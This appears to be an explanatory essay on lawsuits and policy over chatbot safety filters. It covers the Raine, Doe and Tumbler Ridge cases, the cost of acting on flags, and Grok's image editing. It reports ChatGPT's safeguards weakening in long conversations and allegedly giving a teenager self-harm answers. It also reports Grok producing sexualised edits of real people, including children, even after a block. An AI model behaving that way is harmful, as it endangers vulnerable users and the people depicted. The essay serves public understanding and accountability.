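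Even if ChatGPT pointed Adam to help 100 times, it could still have given him dangerous answers. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might first suggest a hotline and much later give an answer that breaks its rules. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It safely handled all requests for self-harm instructions made in a single prompt, but only 73.5% of those made in longer conversations, which may also have been harder to handle. An output filter that judges each answer separately should not weaken in this way, but it helps only if the company lets it block answers.

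In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others in February, over the family's objection, and paused all 12 until the court system assigned a trial judge. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1. The two sides disagree over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, in which case the strict rules on defective products would not apply.

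Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI on October 14, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix 2026: *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

Since the Raines sued, OpenAI has introduced parental controls, which the family criticises as optional and easy to get around. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, that this had made it less useful to many people, and that the company could now relax most of the restrictions. By April 2026, OpenAI was testing alerts to a trusted contact when a user appears to be in a mental health crisis, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026).

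### Two accounts that OpenAI closed

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, OpenAI acted on a warning but reversed its decision a day later. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who came to believe he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He used ChatGPT to write reports that imitated psychological assessments of his former girlfriend, the plaintiff, and sent them to her family, friends and business contacts. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. On August 29, it told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored it.

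Doe alleges that an automated system closed the account and that a member of the safety team restored it. She has no direct access to the chats and learned of these events from emails the man copied her on. The emails quoted in the complaint do not state who or what made either decision. Her lawyers also write that the reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but she knows of that title from a screenshot the man sent about four weeks later.

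The weapons flag could have been a false positive. Many of the man's files were about breathing, and some were about suffocation, which a weapons filter might misread. If so, a reviewer who checked only for weapons could have been right to restore the account and still have missed that he was unwell and fixated on a real person. Filters that sort danger into categories make this mistake more likely, because a reviewer may check only the flagged category without considering the person's overall state.

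Doe's own warning is harder to explain away. In November 2025, she wrote to OpenAI, named the man and his email address, and asked it to ban him. A support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she alleges she heard nothing more. In January 2026, police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts for communicating bomb threats and for assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. His ChatGPT Pro subscription cost $200 a month, very little compared with the cost of a lawsuit. If money played a part in OpenAI's response, saving staff time is a likelier motive than keeping his subscription.

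On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then herself. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), one of the victims' complaints alleges that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account but did not tell the police, for which Altman later apologised. The complaint also alleges that the safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, and that the shooter opened a second account and continued her conversations.

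### The cost of acting on a flag

These cases suggest why a company might detect a danger and do little about it. Scoring a message costs almost nothing, but the responses most likely to help take staff time and can hurt someone if the alarm is wrong. The table uses Levenson's price for screening a short prompt and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid for labelling work in Kenya.

| Step | Cost to the company | Harm if the alarm is false |
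|---|---|---|
| Score the message | About 0.003 cents | None, if nobody acts on the score |
| Show a hotline number | Almost nothing | Mild annoyance |
| End the conversation | Saves computing, but may lose a subscriber | The user loses help or company |
| Have a person read it for five minutes | About $1 | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Alert a relative or the police | More staff time and legal risk | The user may face exposure, punishment or a frightening police visit |

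Five minutes of human review costs roughly 35,000 times as much as scoring a message with a filter, so a company can afford to detect danger in many more messages than its staff can investigate.

OpenAI's reviewers can report threats against other people to the police, but under its 2025 policy ChatGPT directed suicidal users to professional help instead, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Privacy is a serious reason for this distinction. A teenager may be confiding in ChatGPT because his parents are the problem, and he may stop confiding in anyone if he expects to be reported. But OpenAI could have had a trained person read Adam's conversations, or stopped ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers, without calling the police.

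### How many people a company would have to contact

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, express suicidal thoughts or plans, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case. Altman has estimated that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had probably discussed it with ChatGPT. This is only a rough guess, because he based it on ChatGPT's share of the world's population rather than on user records. If both figures are right, about one in 800 of the people who express such thoughts in a given week will die.

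Whether the other 799 are false alarms depends on what the company does. If it offers those people a hotline number, most are not false alarms, because someone who talks about suicide may need help even if they would have survived without it. If it sends the police to prevent an imminent death, nearly all are false alarms. A filter can be accurate enough for offering a hotline number but, at the same threshold, far too inaccurate for sending the police.

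Having people read each of the 1.2 million users' conversations for five minutes a week would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. This would cost $65 million a year at $12.50 an hour, or $260 million for mental health professionals at four times that rate.

A cascade, in which people review only the accounts with the most worrying patterns, would cut this cost. If one in 100 of these users showed a pattern like Adam's, with many flags and more each week, spending half an hour on each would take about 150 reviewers and cost roughly $16 million a year at the higher rate. The base rate is a good reason not to have a person investigate every alarming message, but a much weaker reason to ignore an account with hundreds of flags. It is weaker still in the Tumbler Ridge case if, as the families allege, reviewers had already read the material and recommended telling the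 police.

Even a careful reviewer will misjudge many people, because most people who write about violence never commit any. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear and worried that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, blamed the company's "incompetence and greed" and called for laws that require it to report dangers.

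OpenAI has since moved towards reporting more users to the police. It now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with the country's police and to keep reviewing how it judges whether a risk is imminent and credible. Broader criteria will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

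Liability could also discourage companies from looking for danger. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts hold companies responsible only for dangers they knew about, every stored flag becomes possible evidence against them, and they can reduce their liability by looking less carefully. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when moderating its message boards exposed it to liability. Courts could avoid creating this incentive by also considering what a reasonable company would have detected.

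### What the lawsuits leave out

One law firm, Edelson PC, represents the Raines, Doe and the Tumbler Ridge families. Lawyers choose cases in which something terrible happened and the company appears to have had a warning. Someone who called a hotline because ChatGPT suggested it, or gave up a violent plan after losing an account, has no reason to sue. The 33 coordinated lawsuits therefore can't show how often OpenAI's filters succeed, or whether failures are becoming more common.

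Some failures also never lead to lawsuits. Adam's parents learned of his conversations only because they searched his devices after he died, and other families may never look. To estimate how often detection leads to help, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, what the company did and what happened to the users afterwards. Even with that information, a flag that seems decisive after a death may have been hard to distinguish from thousands of others when it appeared.

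### Grok's image editing

Public and legal pressure can make a company block a harm it previously allowed. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation and editing on its network to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of abusive pictures and may have made users easier to trace, but the customers who brought in money could still make them. The British government called the change insulting to victims. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images on the network to show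 real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

xAI had good commercial reasons to give way. It risked fines and the loss of whole countries, and it could refuse an edit without paying anyone to investigate the user. The harm was also easy to prove, because anyone could look at the pictures. A suicidal user's conversation is private, and helping him may require a person's time, so public pressure usually comes only after a death.

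The new block was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. The reporters could test the block by uploading photographs of themselves and one another, but no reporter can check in the same way whether OpenAI has a person read a conversation after its filter flags it.
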